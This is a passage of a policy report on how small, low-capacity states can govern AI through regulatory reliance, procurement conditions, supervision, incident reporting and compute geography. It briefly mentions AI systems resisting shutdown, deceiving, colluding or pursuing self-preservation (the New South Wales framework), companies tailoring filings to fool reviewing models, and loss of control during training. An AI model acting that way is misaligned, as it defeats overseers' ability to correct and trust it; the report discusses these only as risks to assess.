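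The median time to a recommendation rose from five months in 2014 to nine months from 2015 to 2017 and 18 months in 2018, then fell to nine in 2019. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* reports a median of 12 months for the 333 files assessed by the end of 2021. These figures exclude the time countries take afterwards. Most of the problems were administrative. Some countries sent the reviewers' questions to companies late or not at all, and most tracked applications by hand. Some companies sent different files to different countries, which defeats the purpose of a joint review. Of the 203 products on which the scheme had finished work by October 2019, 56 percent got a positive recommendation, 20 percent got a negative one, and companies withdrew the rest.

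A joint recommendation can also have very different effects across countries. East African states run a similar scheme, and *Harmonization of medical products regulation* lists the outcomes of 15 applications that went through it. Tanzania's mainland authority registered all 15, Kenya 13, Rwanda nine and Uganda seven, but Burundi and Zanzibar registered only one each. Burundi and Rwanda had no formal way to rely on other regulators.

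The African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, is trying to provide safety checks that states across the continent can rely on. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026), some of whom work on the project, report in *The African Medicines Agency* that 31 states had ratified the agency's treaty by December 2025. The agency planned to start with 43 core staff and hire another 150 by 2030. Its opinions aren't binding. In a pilot that began in 2023, governments lent 78 assessors and 72 inspectors, who approved 12 products, rejected two and deferred seven. Approved products took 194 to 208 days to reach the continental list. Côte d'Ivoire then approved one within two working days, Tanzania within ten, Ghana within 21 and Zambia within 28.

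Many other authorities went back to full national reviews, partly because nobody had told them what to do after receiving a continental opinion. Some also lacked the legal power to rely on one. Ismail and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how many had that power. They write in one place that 31 national regulators had the necessary laws by mid-2025, and in another that only some of the 31 ratifying states did. The second account fits better with what the regulators did.

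Pooled systems also depend on whoever pays for the centre. WHO's medicines department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after cuts in foreign aid.

### Ships and airlines

Weak medicines regulators rely on the work of strong ones, but in shipping, international law makes weak states responsible for companies that operate all over the world. A merchant ship's owner can choose which country registers it, and that country, called the flag state, is supposed to make sure the ship is safe. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world fleet by tonnage. Critics call such registries *flags of convenience* because most of the owners have little other connection with the country. The flag state usually leaves technical surveys to a private classification society that the owner hires, much as Gujarat's factories used to hire their own auditors.

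European governments lost patience with this after the tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany in 1978. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, fourteen maritime authorities agreed to coordinate *port state control*. An inspector boards a foreign ship in port, checks its certificates and inspects it more closely if something seems wrong. The inspector can hold the ship until the owner fixes serious defects. The authorities share their results in a database and publish white, grey and black lists of flags. They inspect ships under blacklisted flags more often, and can ban a ship from all their ports if they detain it repeatedly. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's coasts.

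There is some evidence that relying on another regulator's safety checks works. In *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied Swedish records and found about 60 percent fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. They counted defects rather than accidents, though, and owners may fix mainly what inspectors look at. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the Paris white list for years. American-based companies run both registries and are funded by the fees, so a state with few officials can keep a decent register if it hires competent people and foreign ports check the results. Owners of bad ships can still move them to a laxer flag.

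Aviation adds a check on the regulators themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run compulsory audits of national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing safety problems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign authorities itself since 1992. If an authority fails, that country's airlines can't add routes to the United States. An airline that wants to expand then has a good reason to press its government to pay for better inspectors.

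Nigeria is an encouraging case. After three airliner crashes killed more than 300 people there in 2005 and 2006, a new law gave the aviation authority more independence, and in 2010 it earned the FAA's top rating. But two years later a Dana Air jet crashed in Lagos, killing all 153 people on board. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen worldwide since the 1990s, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved, so it's hard to say how much audits like the FAA's contributed. Audits can also take years to bring improvement. The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015 and didn't restore its rating until 2025.

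The comparison with AI is imperfect. Most frontier developers are in the United States, which has plenty of capacity but whose federal government opposes individual US states' laws on frontier AI. The closest equivalent to a port is the EU's market, which developers want to enter. A small state has no comparable market, but it could join a group that shares inspection results and acts on them together. It would also benefit from an AI version of the ICAO audits, since no organisation yet grades AI regulators as WHO grades medicines regulators and ICAO grades aviation regulators.

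### What a shared file on a frontier model would contain

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to use a frontier model to answer patients' questions in Swahili. Three foreign bodies hold documents that would help.

| Body | What it could share | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The developer's full model report, the Office's questions and any tests of its own, and incident reports | Kenya would need a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
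| California | Incident reports and summaries of the developer's internal risk assessments (safety frameworks are already public) | SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of American government, but doesn't mention foreign regulators |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test results and methods | Developers give it access voluntarily, so it would probably need their consent |

Article 78 of the EU AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under such an agreement. But South Africa's experience suggests that Kenya should first ask the developer, which has most of these documents and wants the contract. The ministry could buy the system only if the developer provides the unredacted European report.

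Kenyan officials would then have to check that they were getting the same model. This is harder than with a pill, because two AI products with the same name can differ in their hidden instructions, the filters that screen requests and any extra training. The developer could sign a statement listing the version and its safeguards, and promise to report changes. Officials could also run a rough check by sending the same few hundred harmless but borderline requests to the model from Nairobi and from Brussels and comparing how often it refused.

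Kenya would still have to answer some questions itself. The EU may have accepted a risk because European hospitals have doctors who can catch the model's mistakes, while a rural clinic in Turkana may have nobody to do so. Kenyan officials would have to choose which uses to allow, test the model in local languages and decide who could switch it off after an accident. A cybersecurity agency might also want to know how the model could help attackers, whether or not any ministry bought it.

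A company also can't legally sell a drug until medicines regulators approve it, and most AI laws give regulators no such power. Anyone in Kenya with an internet connection can use a new model on the day it comes out. Reliance would therefore have to inform decisions that the state does control, such as what its own ministries buy. It would also have to be quick, because if a joint review took 200 days, as the African pilot did, the developer might replace the model before the review ended. Regulators could review the developer's safety methods thoroughly once, then read a short update for each new version.

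### When the trusted regulator is wrong

Relying on another regulator's safety checks can go badly wrong, as it did in aviation. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and authorities around the world largely accepted the result. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Countries that had relied on the FAA could still ground the plane themselves, and many did so before the FAA acted. China grounded it the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. A law requiring countries to accept the FAA's decisions automatically would have made it harder for them to act first.

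A small AI regulator should keep the same freedom and avoid depending on a single source. If the AI Office came under political pressure to approve a model, results from the UK institute might reveal the problem. But the two could make the same mistake if they used the same tests or relied on the same figures from the developer. There may also be little to rely on for now, because the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers only in August 2026.

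If the trusted regulator keeps its reasons secret, a relying state learns only that the regulator has raised no objection. It can't tell whether the regulator tested for a danger and found nothing, or never tested for it. Kenyan officials should at least ask for a list of the tests, with the date and language of each, which even a heavily redacted report could include.

Local languages are the most obvious gap in another regulator's safety checks. At the February 2026 launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water" (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). A model might therefore miss an emergency, and even competent testers would not find this mistake by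 testing in English.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe similar findings from India. Three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition found that services that scored well on Western test data did much worse with Indian faces and voices. These systems were narrower than a frontier model, but relying on the foreign score would be the same mistake. Local testing needs fluent speakers and people who know the clinic, and a small state has more of them than the AI Office does.

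### The institutes and networks that exist

The nearest thing to WHO's system is an international network of government AI safety institutes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are in the Global South. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, calls Kenya the only Global South member, presumably because he doesn't count Singapore. The institutes have an average budget of about $10 million and a few dozen staff each. They focus on the dangers of frontier models, so their work could fill some gaps in a small state's knowledge, but they don't monitor systems already in use.

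Kenya's seat gives it contact with people who test models and a chance to influence what they test. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which Kenya and several other members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Swahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. This is direct evidence that institutes can pool their work and that a country with few specialists can contribute something the others lack. But because the models were already public, the exercise didn't show whether members would share confidential results about a company's unreleased model.

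Membership doesn't give Kenya any right to see such results. Most of the institutes can't compel a developer to hand over a model (the EU's AI Office is the main exception), and they publish only some of their findings. A medicines authority that joins WHO's procedure can expect a full report on each drug a company submits, but the AI network has no equivalent promise and no deadline.

Regional bodies have mostly produced guidance so far. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers 55 member states, but Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe it as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement later. The November 2025 summit between the African Union and the EU was an obvious place to arrange the sharing of safety reports, but it ended without any working framework for AI governance, according to Musoni and Mabika in *How Africa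 and Europe could create global AI governance rules*. The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, and its leaders backed a regional AI safety network the following year.

Researchers are building networks of their own. The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) describes a new African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security that the Center is setting up with the University of Cape Town. The Center also runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from five African countries, India and Indonesia. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI plans to write multilingual tests and advice for governments that buy AI. None of these groups is a regulator, and they may end up competing for the same few experts and donors. At the February launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a responsible AI centre in Chennai, asked the many new networks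 to coordinate.

The shortage of local evaluators is severe. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in the past decade. They blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, arguing that people learn to audit once someone pays for audits. Their organisation sells such audits, but experience in medicines regulation offers some support for their argument. ZaZiBoNa held sixteen training sessions in its first six years, while its assessors worked on real applications.

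Experience with joint medicine reviews also suggests that a joint AI regulator would develop slowly. ASEAN countries completed only ten joint assessments between 2017 and the end of 2025, whereas ZaZiBoNa had recommended 211 products since 2013. Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo could share a set of Swahili safety tests, which would be a much smaller project.

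## Which domestic rules can a small regulator run?

A shared set of Swahili safety tests would do little good unless somebody in Kenya could act on the results. In most countries, the bodies that can act are older than AI policy. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, and 113 of them existed before they took on AI. About half of the 144 can enforce rules, but very few of those created specifically for AI can.

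A small state could therefore add AI duties to work that its ministries, central bank and cybersecurity agency already do. The working examples come from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and New South Wales, all of which have well-staffed governments. These examples are direct evidence of how such rules are written, but any claim about how they would work in a low-capacity state is an inference.

### Conditions in government purchasing

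A government that buys an AI system can demand evidence before it signs the contract. A supplier that refuses loses the sale, so the government does not have to collect a fine abroad.

Japan's ministries follow the Digital Agency's *Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026). The current version took effect on 1 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI*. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドラインについて* (2025), a summary of the first version, explains the procedure. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who writes the rules for staff and oversees the risks. Officials use one check sheet to draft the specification and another to draft the contract. Once the system is running, they check its safety and quality regularly and report any problems to the chief AI officer.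 Schwab and colleagues add that the check sheets require verification before release and after a major model update.

New South Wales, an Australian state, requires its agencies to use an AI assessment framework that includes some frontier safety questions. Agencies have to consider whether they could shut a system down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. An ordinary agency probably can't run its own tests for deception, so its answer will depend on what the developer tells it.

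Kenya's health ministry could quickly copy Japan's check sheets, but Kenya would struggle to find a qualified chief AI officer for every ministry. The checks after each update would probably lapse first. A shorter list of requirements might be workable. The supplier would have to name the exact model, hand over its test results, give notice of changes and let the ministry suspend the system. Procurement lawyers could write these terms into a standard contract, and one technical adviser could review the suppliers' answers for several ministries.

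The list would cover only what the government buys, so it would miss a nurse who uses a free chatbot on her own phone. It also depends on officials being willing to reject a bid, which is doubtful if the minister has already announced the project. A developer might refuse a small contract that demanded new tests, though it would have more reason to comply if several countries used the same list. Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, warns that purchasing rules that favour domestic suppliers could lead to protectionism. None of the texts in Schwab and colleagues' sample favours domestic suppliers.

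### Supervision by central banks and other regulators

A bank needs a licence, so its supervisor can influence how it uses AI without waiting for a new law. The UAE's central bank did this in February 2026 with guidance for the financial institutions it licenses. According to Out-Law's *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, the central bank expects them to list all their AI models, investigate their suppliers and periodically stress-test their systems for bias. Customers can ask for a human to review a decision, and the bank remains responsible for the outcome even if it bought the system. The guidance isn't binding, but in practice a bank that ignores it risks its licence, according to the expert review that Schwab and colleagues commissioned.

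*If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Singapore. In 2024 the Monetary Authority examined the AI controls at a sample of banks and issued guidance on good practice. The Authority can't fine a bank for ignoring the guidance, but its inspectors can check a bank's records against it and look more closely at banks that fall short.

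A little evidence suggests that this kind of guidance changes what companies do. Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI, and industry resisted at first. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. This is only one person's account, but anyone can check a chatbot's label, unlike a bank's testing of its loan software, which customers can't see.

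A central bank in a poorer country could start with the list of models. The Nairobi bank that screens loan applicants would record which decisions use AI, who supplied the software, which model it runs on and when somebody last tested it. An examiner could pick one entry and ask to see the test. This takes much less skill than validating the model, the kind of work supervisors avoided when they left out Basel's rules on banks' own risk models.

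Kashyap wants the bank to do the local testing, because a model's results on English data don't show how well it reads Indonesian loan files. The contract should also require the supplier to report incidents by a deadline and cooperate with inspections. If the supplier won't disclose enough, the bank has to test more, use the system for less or do without it. A large bank could manage this, but a rural lender may have no more machine-learning staff than its supervisor and very little bargaining power with the supplier.

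Sector supervision is also weak on dangers from the model itself. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions in rules for single sectors such as finance and health. Only four concern evaluating the underlying general-purpose model, and none of the four is enforceable.

### Incident reports through cybersecurity channels

Many governments have a computer emergency response team (CERT), an office that receives reports of cyberattacks and helps contain them. Funding for a CERT is fairly easy to justify because cyberattacks can be costly. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) reports that a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica cost about 2.4 percent of the country's annual GDP.

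India's CERT already requires organizations to report certain incidents within six hours, and its guidelines now include attacks that use AI to exploit vulnerabilities. Israel instead adapted a financial reporting channel, through which its anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes. The authority can later separate those reports from the rest.

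To be enforceable, a reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Schwab and colleagues found 27 reporting provisions, of which 19 state no consequence. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are in EU law, and the third applies to courts in Brazil. India's AI guidelines leave out penalties to encourage companies to report. That may suit a small regulator, which would rarely manage to impose a penalty anyway and needs the information more than the power to punish.

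If a state uses its computer emergency response team (CERT) to collect AI incident reports, the CERT will still hear only about events it was set up to handle, such as data theft and server failures. If a chatbot at a clinic in Turkana tells a woman in labour to stay at home, the clinic has no reason to contact the CERT. The state could make serious injury a reason to report and add fields for the model's name and version to the form. The CERT would then have to pass medical cases to the health ministry, since its own staff couldn't judge them.

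Investigators may also want the conversation itself. American privacy law can prevent a company from giving users' messages to a foreign authority without a treaty or special agreement (Dias, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI). The clinic could avoid much of this problem by keeping its own logs securely and with the patients' knowledge.

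A fault in a model might look like a local mistake in one report from Turkana, but ten reports from different countries could reveal it. No body in Schwab and colleagues' sample is responsible for combining reports across models and companies. They cite Iradukunda's proposal that states keep incident databases using the same harm categories as the EU's Code of Practice and share them with the AI Office, which can investigate developers. This would give a small state access to the EU's enforcement powers, but Brussels would decide which cases to pursue.

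### Filing safety documents that already exist

Developers already write safety frameworks and model reports for the EU and California. A small state could require suppliers to file copies for its officials to rely on. Many assessments never reach an official. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in Schwab and colleagues' sample require anyone to send the result to a named authority.

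One clerk could check whether a supplier has filed the required document, whether it covers the version on sale, and whether it is up to date. Some foreign companies would ignore reminders, so the sanction should fall on local buyers. Ministries and licensed banks could use a model only if its supplier had filed. Requiring a local contact person, as Vietnam's law does, would give the clerk someone to call.

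The public documents are easy to collect, but the full EU model report is confidential. Before asking for it, the state would need secure storage and a law that protects trade secrets, because one leak could end the developer's cooperation. As a simpler starting point, Kashyap suggests using the EU code's documentation template for questions to suppliers.

Dias warns that developing countries that impose similar duties could face the same tariff threats as the EU, with far less power to resist them. Even requesting a copy carries some of that risk.

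The duty also misses some models. A developer that sells in neither Europe nor California may have nothing to file, and a start-up that adapts a downloaded model may have no supplier to ask. Even a complete file does not by itself stop someone from asking a model about nerve agents. But a cybersecurity agency could learn from it which dangers the developer tested for, and none of the other three duties routinely provides that information.

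### Where auditors are scarce

Where a country has independent auditors, they could supply some of the missing expertise. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia about *AI assurance*, which means checking whether an AI system deserves trust and reporting the result. The practitioners described shortages of money, computing power and trained people. Certification bodies often lack the staff to cover AI, and many skilled people move abroad for better pay.

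Large-scale testing is expensive. Stanford's HELM project ran more than 17 million queries to compare 30 language models. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and testing the open ones took about 19,500 hours of processor time. A regulator checking one model for one use would need far less testing, but it would have to write local tests. A standard bias test leaves out caste, for example, so researchers in India had to revise its questions, translate them into seven languages and have people check the translations before using it.

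Demand for assurance is weak too. One interviewee said that the companies buying it in the Global South are mainly those with international clients, and that they do so because of rules such as the EU AI Act. A local audit requirement would increase demand but could easily overwhelm supply.

Suppose a country has four competent audit teams that can each complete five audits a year, and a new law requires annual audits of 200 systems. The teams can audit only 20, and the companies behind the other 180 will look for somebody willing to sign off without a proper audit, much as Gujarat's factories bought cheap audits from auditors they chose themselves. The regulator would learn more if it picked the 20 most important systems, assigned the teams itself and paid them from a common fund.

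For everyone else, Dias suggests checking organisations' practices where technical tests are too difficult. An auditor can check whether a hospital has made someone responsible for its AI, trained its staff and written a plan for failures. These checks are cheap and can expose obvious neglect, but a hospital could pass them all and still use a model that misreads Swahili. Dias also warns that strict professional standards could drive local auditors out of business. A regulator might do better to accredit teams that combine a statistician, a nurse and fluent speakers of the patients' languages than to insist on an international certificate.

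### AI tools for regulators

Regulators could also use AI to do some of the reading. Schwab and colleagues' research suggests how this might work, although it involved researchers and applies to regulators only by analogy. Language models helped extract 471 of the project's 587 records from laws and policies, including 98 from translated texts. Besides the routine check against the original text, a second researcher reviewed any entry the team had marked as doubtful.

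These figures measure how much the team used the models. The team's statement doesn't give the share of proposals that were wrong or the time saved, and a small regulator would need both. An office could measure them by having officials and a model sort the same few hundred complaints separately, then comparing how long each took and how many urgent complaints each missed.

Safety filings are harder to review with a model than statutes are, because the company that writes them has a stake in the result. If it knows that a model will read the filing first, it can tailor the text to the model. Officials should still read the sections on the most serious dangers themselves.

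Dias lists free testing software that runs large sets of questions automatically, including Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, Project Moonshot from Singapore and Petri from Anthropic. A regulator that uses these tools can avoid writing its own, but it still needs good questions in local languages, somebody who understands the results and money for computing. Renting processors from Google Cloud costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month, depending on their power.

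These tools can make a regulator depend on the companies it oversees. If Kenyan officials used Claude to review filings from Anthropic, the company would be supplying both the evidence and the tool used to assess it. Anthropic could also raise the price, or change the model so that this year's results no longer matched last year's. One developer's confidential documents might end up on a competitor's servers. Using models from two companies reduces some of these problems, and Schwab and colleagues did so to check their translations. For confidential files, an office could run an openly available model on its own computers, if it had the equipment and someone to maintain it.

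Suppliers can gain influence even before a regulator exists. Chowdhury and Das write that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy. Google sells cloud services, and a Google report that recommended putting them first also guided the strategy.

### Which comes first, the law or the capacity?

Chowdhury and Das want governments to put four things in place before they build an elaborate system of AI rules:

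- government databases that can exchange data
- one well-funded regulator with real authority
- training for civil servants before they deploy AI
- a focus on two or three sectors

An unenforceable law arguably does harm because it leads citizens to think they have protection when they don't. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an ethics council that still didn't exist in April 2026. In the AGILE Index of 40 countries, middle-income countries trail high-income ones by more than 40 percentage points on the capacity to put AI rules into practice.

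Supporters of early legislation argue that AI is already hurting people. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) argues that inaction lets risks and inequalities grow. Chowdhury and Das agree that countries shouldn't wait, and cite biased credit decisions and deepfakes that abusers use against women. They therefore disagree with supporters of early legislation mostly about how much the first law should contain.

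Passing a law can also create the capacity to enforce it. Parliaments are unlikely to fund an office that has no legal duties, and Kenya's data protection authority grew from ten staff into a busy regulator after the law passed. But a law doesn't guarantee a budget, and Cape Verde waited fourteen years for its authority. Dias lists regulation among the main drivers of demand for assurance, which suggests that some auditors will train only once a law gives them customers.

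Existing law can deal with some harms in the meantime. The Tony Blair Institute points to a $1.6 billion lawsuit by former Facebook moderators, which Kenyan courts allowed to proceed under labour law in 2024. It also describes how India told technology companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after industry objected. A rule covering every new product is hard to sustain, even for a government much larger than Kenya's.

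The four foundations aren't equally urgent. A central bank can ask for a list of AI models even if government databases can't exchange data, but it can't do much with the list if nobody on its staff understands it. A sensible first law might create the filing duty, let existing regulators demand documents, and fund a few specialists for them to share. Parliament could add broader duties after those officials had completed some cases. But until then, people harmed outside the supervised sectors would have less protection, and the government might never get around to the second law.

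The ratings below are judgments about the simplest version of each duty in a small state.

| Duty | Staff needed | Dependence on foreign cooperation | Main risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Low: procurement lawyers and a shared technical adviser | Medium: the supplier has to answer | Failures in public services |
| Sector supervision | Medium: existing examiners with some training | Low for lists and local tests, higher for supplier documents | Unfair decisions, fraud and outages |
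| Incident reports | Medium: someone on duty, plus experts in other ministries | Low to receive a report, high to investigate the model | Cyberattacks, and injuries if the state widens the trigger |
| Filing safety documents | Low: a clerk and an occasional expert reader | High: the developer has to supply the documents | Dangerous model capabilities, through information only |

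## How much do weakly enforced rules add to global AI safety?

A tally of AI legislation counts a licensing system that nobody runs the same as a duty that one clerk can run. It measures *nominal coverage*, where a rule exists on paper, rather than *effective coverage*, where companies do what the rule requires. Cape Verde had a data protection law for fourteen years before it had an authority to enforce it. Fewer than a quarter of the AI provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are binding law in force.

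A rough measure of effective coverage is

share of the relevant activity under a rule × chance that the required conduct occurs

If countries differ, the total is the sum of the products for each country. Activity covered by several countries' laws should count once, at the rate the most effective enforcer achieves.

### What fifty more laws would add

In this invented example, ten developers each train a tenth of all frontier models. Eight of them sell in Europe, where the law requires them to test for dangerous capabilities, and each has a 70 percent chance of testing properly. Effective coverage is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent.

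Fifty small states then impose the same testing duty. Eight of the ten developers already answer to a stronger regulator, so they have no new reason to test. One of the other two sells in some of the fifty states and so falls under their laws, but there is only a 2 percent chance that it will obey them.

The fifty states also require banks to test AI loan software for bias. Countries with 30 percent of the world's AI loan decisions already had such a rule, and 60 percent of the decisions there came from banks that complied. The fifty states account for another 50 percent of the world's AI loan decisions, and their regulators get 20 percent compliance.

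| | Testing frontier models | Testing loan software |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal coverage before | 80% | 30% |
| Effective coverage before | 56% | 18% |
| Activity newly under a rule | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of compliance there | 2% | 20% |
| Gain in effective coverage | 0.2 points | 10 points |
| Nominal coverage after | 90% | 80% |
| Effective coverage after | 56.2% | 28% |

Both duties now look almost universal on paper, but the fifty states raised actual compliance with the application-level duty fifty times as much as compliance with the model-level duty, even though they enforced the application-level duty badly. Doubling compliance among their banks would add another ten points without any new law. Even perfect enforcement against the one developer newly under a rule would add only ten points to compliance with the model-level duty. To gain more, the fifty states would have to make the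 other eight developers test more reliably than Europe does.

The example favors the loan rule by assuming that no bank in the fifty states tested its software before the law. If 5 percent of loan decisions there already came from banks that tested their software, the gain falls to 7.5 points. The measure also treats all activity as equally important, although one untested model could do more damage than thousands of unfair loan decisions. A developer can also run every required test and still miss a danger.

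### Best effort, total effort or weakest link

How much a country's effort adds to everyone's safety depends on how it combines with other countries' efforts. Economists call a benefit a *public good* if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each family builds the dike along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so a family that builds higher than its neighbours gains nothing. Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

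- **Best effort:** safety = the highest individual effort. One country that deflects an asteroid saves everybody.
- **Total effort:** safety = the sum of the efforts. Every country's cut in carbon emissions counts.
- **Weakest link:** safety = the lowest individual effort. Smallpox could come back until every country had got rid of it, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

Suppose five frontier developers take precautions that rate 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 out of 10. Global safety is 9 if it depends on the best effort but 2 if it depends on the weakest link, and in the second case improvements by the first four developers would not raise it.

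Neither Hirshleifer nor Barrett was writing about AI here, so matching their categories to AI risks is a matter of judgement.

| Risk | How efforts combine | Where a small state's effort counts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control during training | Weakest link among frontier developers | Hardly at all, unless it hosts training or handles the chips |
| Misuse of a released model | Weakest link among capable models, plus each country's own defences | Cybersecurity and control of dangerous materials |
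| Failures in local deployment | Total effort | Directly, through its own banks, clinics and ministries |

Preventing loss of control depends on the least careful company that trains frontier models. A weakly enforced law in a country with no such company therefore neither raises nor lowers the risk. Safety research depends more on the most successful effort, since one laboratory could discover and publish a reliable way to contain models. But that method would protect the world only if the least careful developer used it.

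People who want to misuse AI can pick the capable model with the weakest safeguards and the target with the weakest defences. Low-capacity states can therefore make misuse easier even if they have no AI industry. For example, someone planning a biological attack with a model's help would still need materials and a laboratory, and might look for them where controls are poor. An effective law on laboratories would help more than copying another country's rules for model developers.

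Failures in deployment are the easiest for a country to deal with alone. If Kenya makes its clinics test their chatbots, Kenyan patients benefit whatever Nigeria does, so Kenya's government has a reason to pay for the testing. It has less reason to pay for policing a frontier developer, because most of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

In Barrett's analysis, rich countries also have a selfish reason to help poorer ones. They could stop vaccinating against smallpox only once the poorest countries had eliminated it, so they had an interest in helping to pay for vaccination abroad. The same argument supports paying for cybersecurity in countries that attackers could use as a base. It is a much weaker argument for paying for a frontier AI regulator in a country with no frontier developer.

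### Where developers train frontier models

In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

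Training is at least as concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the frontier training compute in Epoch's model database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. The chart sorts models by associated country, so it shows who trained them but not necessarily where the computers were.

The data centres are easier to locate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 companies had opened or begun building more than 60 very large AI data centres, of which China had three. The largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

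Most low-capacity states have nothing comparable. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) report about 260 data centres of all kinds in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. Few of the African sites could train a frontier model.

The distribution of AI computing power among countries may change. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warns that the American lead is fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced giant projects outside the United States, China and Europe, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe by 2031. Some of these projects will probably never open.

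### Could developers move to states with weaker rules?

Moving a data centre to a country with lax rules would help an AI developer avoid regulation less than registering a ship under a lax flag helps a shipowner. The EU's rules apply to any general-purpose model that a company sells in Europe, wherever it trained the model. California's law applies to the developer, so a company based in San Francisco can't escape it by renting servers abroad. Moving would mainly help a developer avoid rules on the training site itself, such as inspections or a limit on the size of training runs, and few countries have such rules.

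The overseas projects are evidence that developers will go where they can get electricity and money. None of the sources above documents a developer moving training to escape a safety rule. But developers seldom disclose where they trained a particular model, so such a move might go unreported.

Several things discourage AI companies from moving training to countries with lax rules. Training needs a huge amount of hardware and electricity in one place. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus, used 200,000 chips that cost $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the largest sites have grown since. A data centre also gives the host government something to seize. A company that has spent billions in a country because its rules are lax has to trust future governments to keep them lax, which is the commitment problem Laffont described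 for electricity investors. Sites abroad may also be harder to defend. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may take more interest in data centres as a way to harm their rivals.

Hosting part of the AI supply chain still doesn't guarantee a country much say over it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities that take place in a country from those its own companies run. Vietnam hosts four positions in the supply chain, including chip assembly and testing, but Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither hosting an activity nor having domestic companies run it gives a government control by itself.

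American export controls are another barrier, because most advanced AI chips are American designs and the United States requires licences to send them to certain countries. But the US government can loosen these controls at any time. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The controls exist mainly to protect America's strategic advantage, so a friendly government with no AI safety rules might get licences easily.

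Smugglers will move large amounts of hardware across borders when the incentive is strong. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that they had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's stock. Some probably went through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

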